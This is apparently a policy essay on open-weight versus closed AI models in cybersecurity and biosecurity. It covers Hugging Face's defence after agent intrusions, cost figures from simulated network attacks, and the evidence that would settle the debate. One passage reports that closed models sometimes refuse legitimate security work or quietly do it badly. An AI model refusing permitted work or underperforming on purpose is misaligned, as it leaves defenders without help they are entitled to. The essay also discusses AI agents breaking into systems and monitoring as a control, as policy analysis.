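Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the database company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had turned to open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini report in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that at their security company, Hacktron, closed models sometimes refuse security work or quietly do it badly, and that export controls can make these models unavailable.

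Open models are also cheap. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated company networks, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED report. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals at $2 to $3 per attempt, and a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% at $17 to $46. At those prices, a small company could run weekly tests with DeepSeek's model for about $100 to $160 a year in model costs, but criminals can use the model at the same low price.

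Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes releasing dangerous capabilities openly, tells The Next Web that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, says open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". His company sells closed models, but he is right that it can cut off a customer, unlike the publisher of an open model.

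The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need quick access to a capable model, but not that everyone else must have it too. Trusted access could have met the need if Hugging Face had already had a suitable account. Programmes such as Project Glasswing would meet this need better if they approved organisations before an emergency and promised not to block their defensive work.

### Findings that should change minds

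Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued early in October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April, because GLM-5.3 was now equally capable and little had changed. After the PHP flaws and other serious disclosures that month, Lambert (2026) largely stood by this in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might understate the turbulence.

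His test may not have started yet. Counting back six to seven months from Barry's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of mid-March to mid-April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. The PHP flaws don't settle the matter either, because the public accounts don't show that an open model found them or that attackers used an open model.

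If open models that undoubtedly matched Mythos circulated for a year without a clear rise in serious outages, people who predicted disaster should worry less about hackers using open models. If investigators repeatedly traced outages to attacks that used open models and that a closed model's monitoring would probably have stopped, supporters of open release should accept limits on the most capable models. Neither result would be much evidence about biological risks.

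People who see rules on developers mainly as a way to prevent harm should change their minds if open models catch up with restricted ones within about four months, several times in a row, and succeed as reliably rather than just occasionally. Tests and incident reports would still help warn defenders. But if the lag on the hardest tasks grew to two years or more, people who think dangerous abilities will spread whatever governments do should accept that restrictions can prevent a good deal of harm. They should also favour longer restrictions if defenders keep finding flaws faster than they fix them, because a short delay would then help little.

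For biology, researchers first need to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. They could give each new open model the same planning and troubleshooting tests as closed models, and let one group in the next laboratory trial use the best open model. If that group did as well as people using the best closed model, restricting the closed model would protect very little, and governments should put most of their effort into screening every DNA order. If the group did much worse, developers would have good reason to keep their restrictions while governments extended screening to every buyer.
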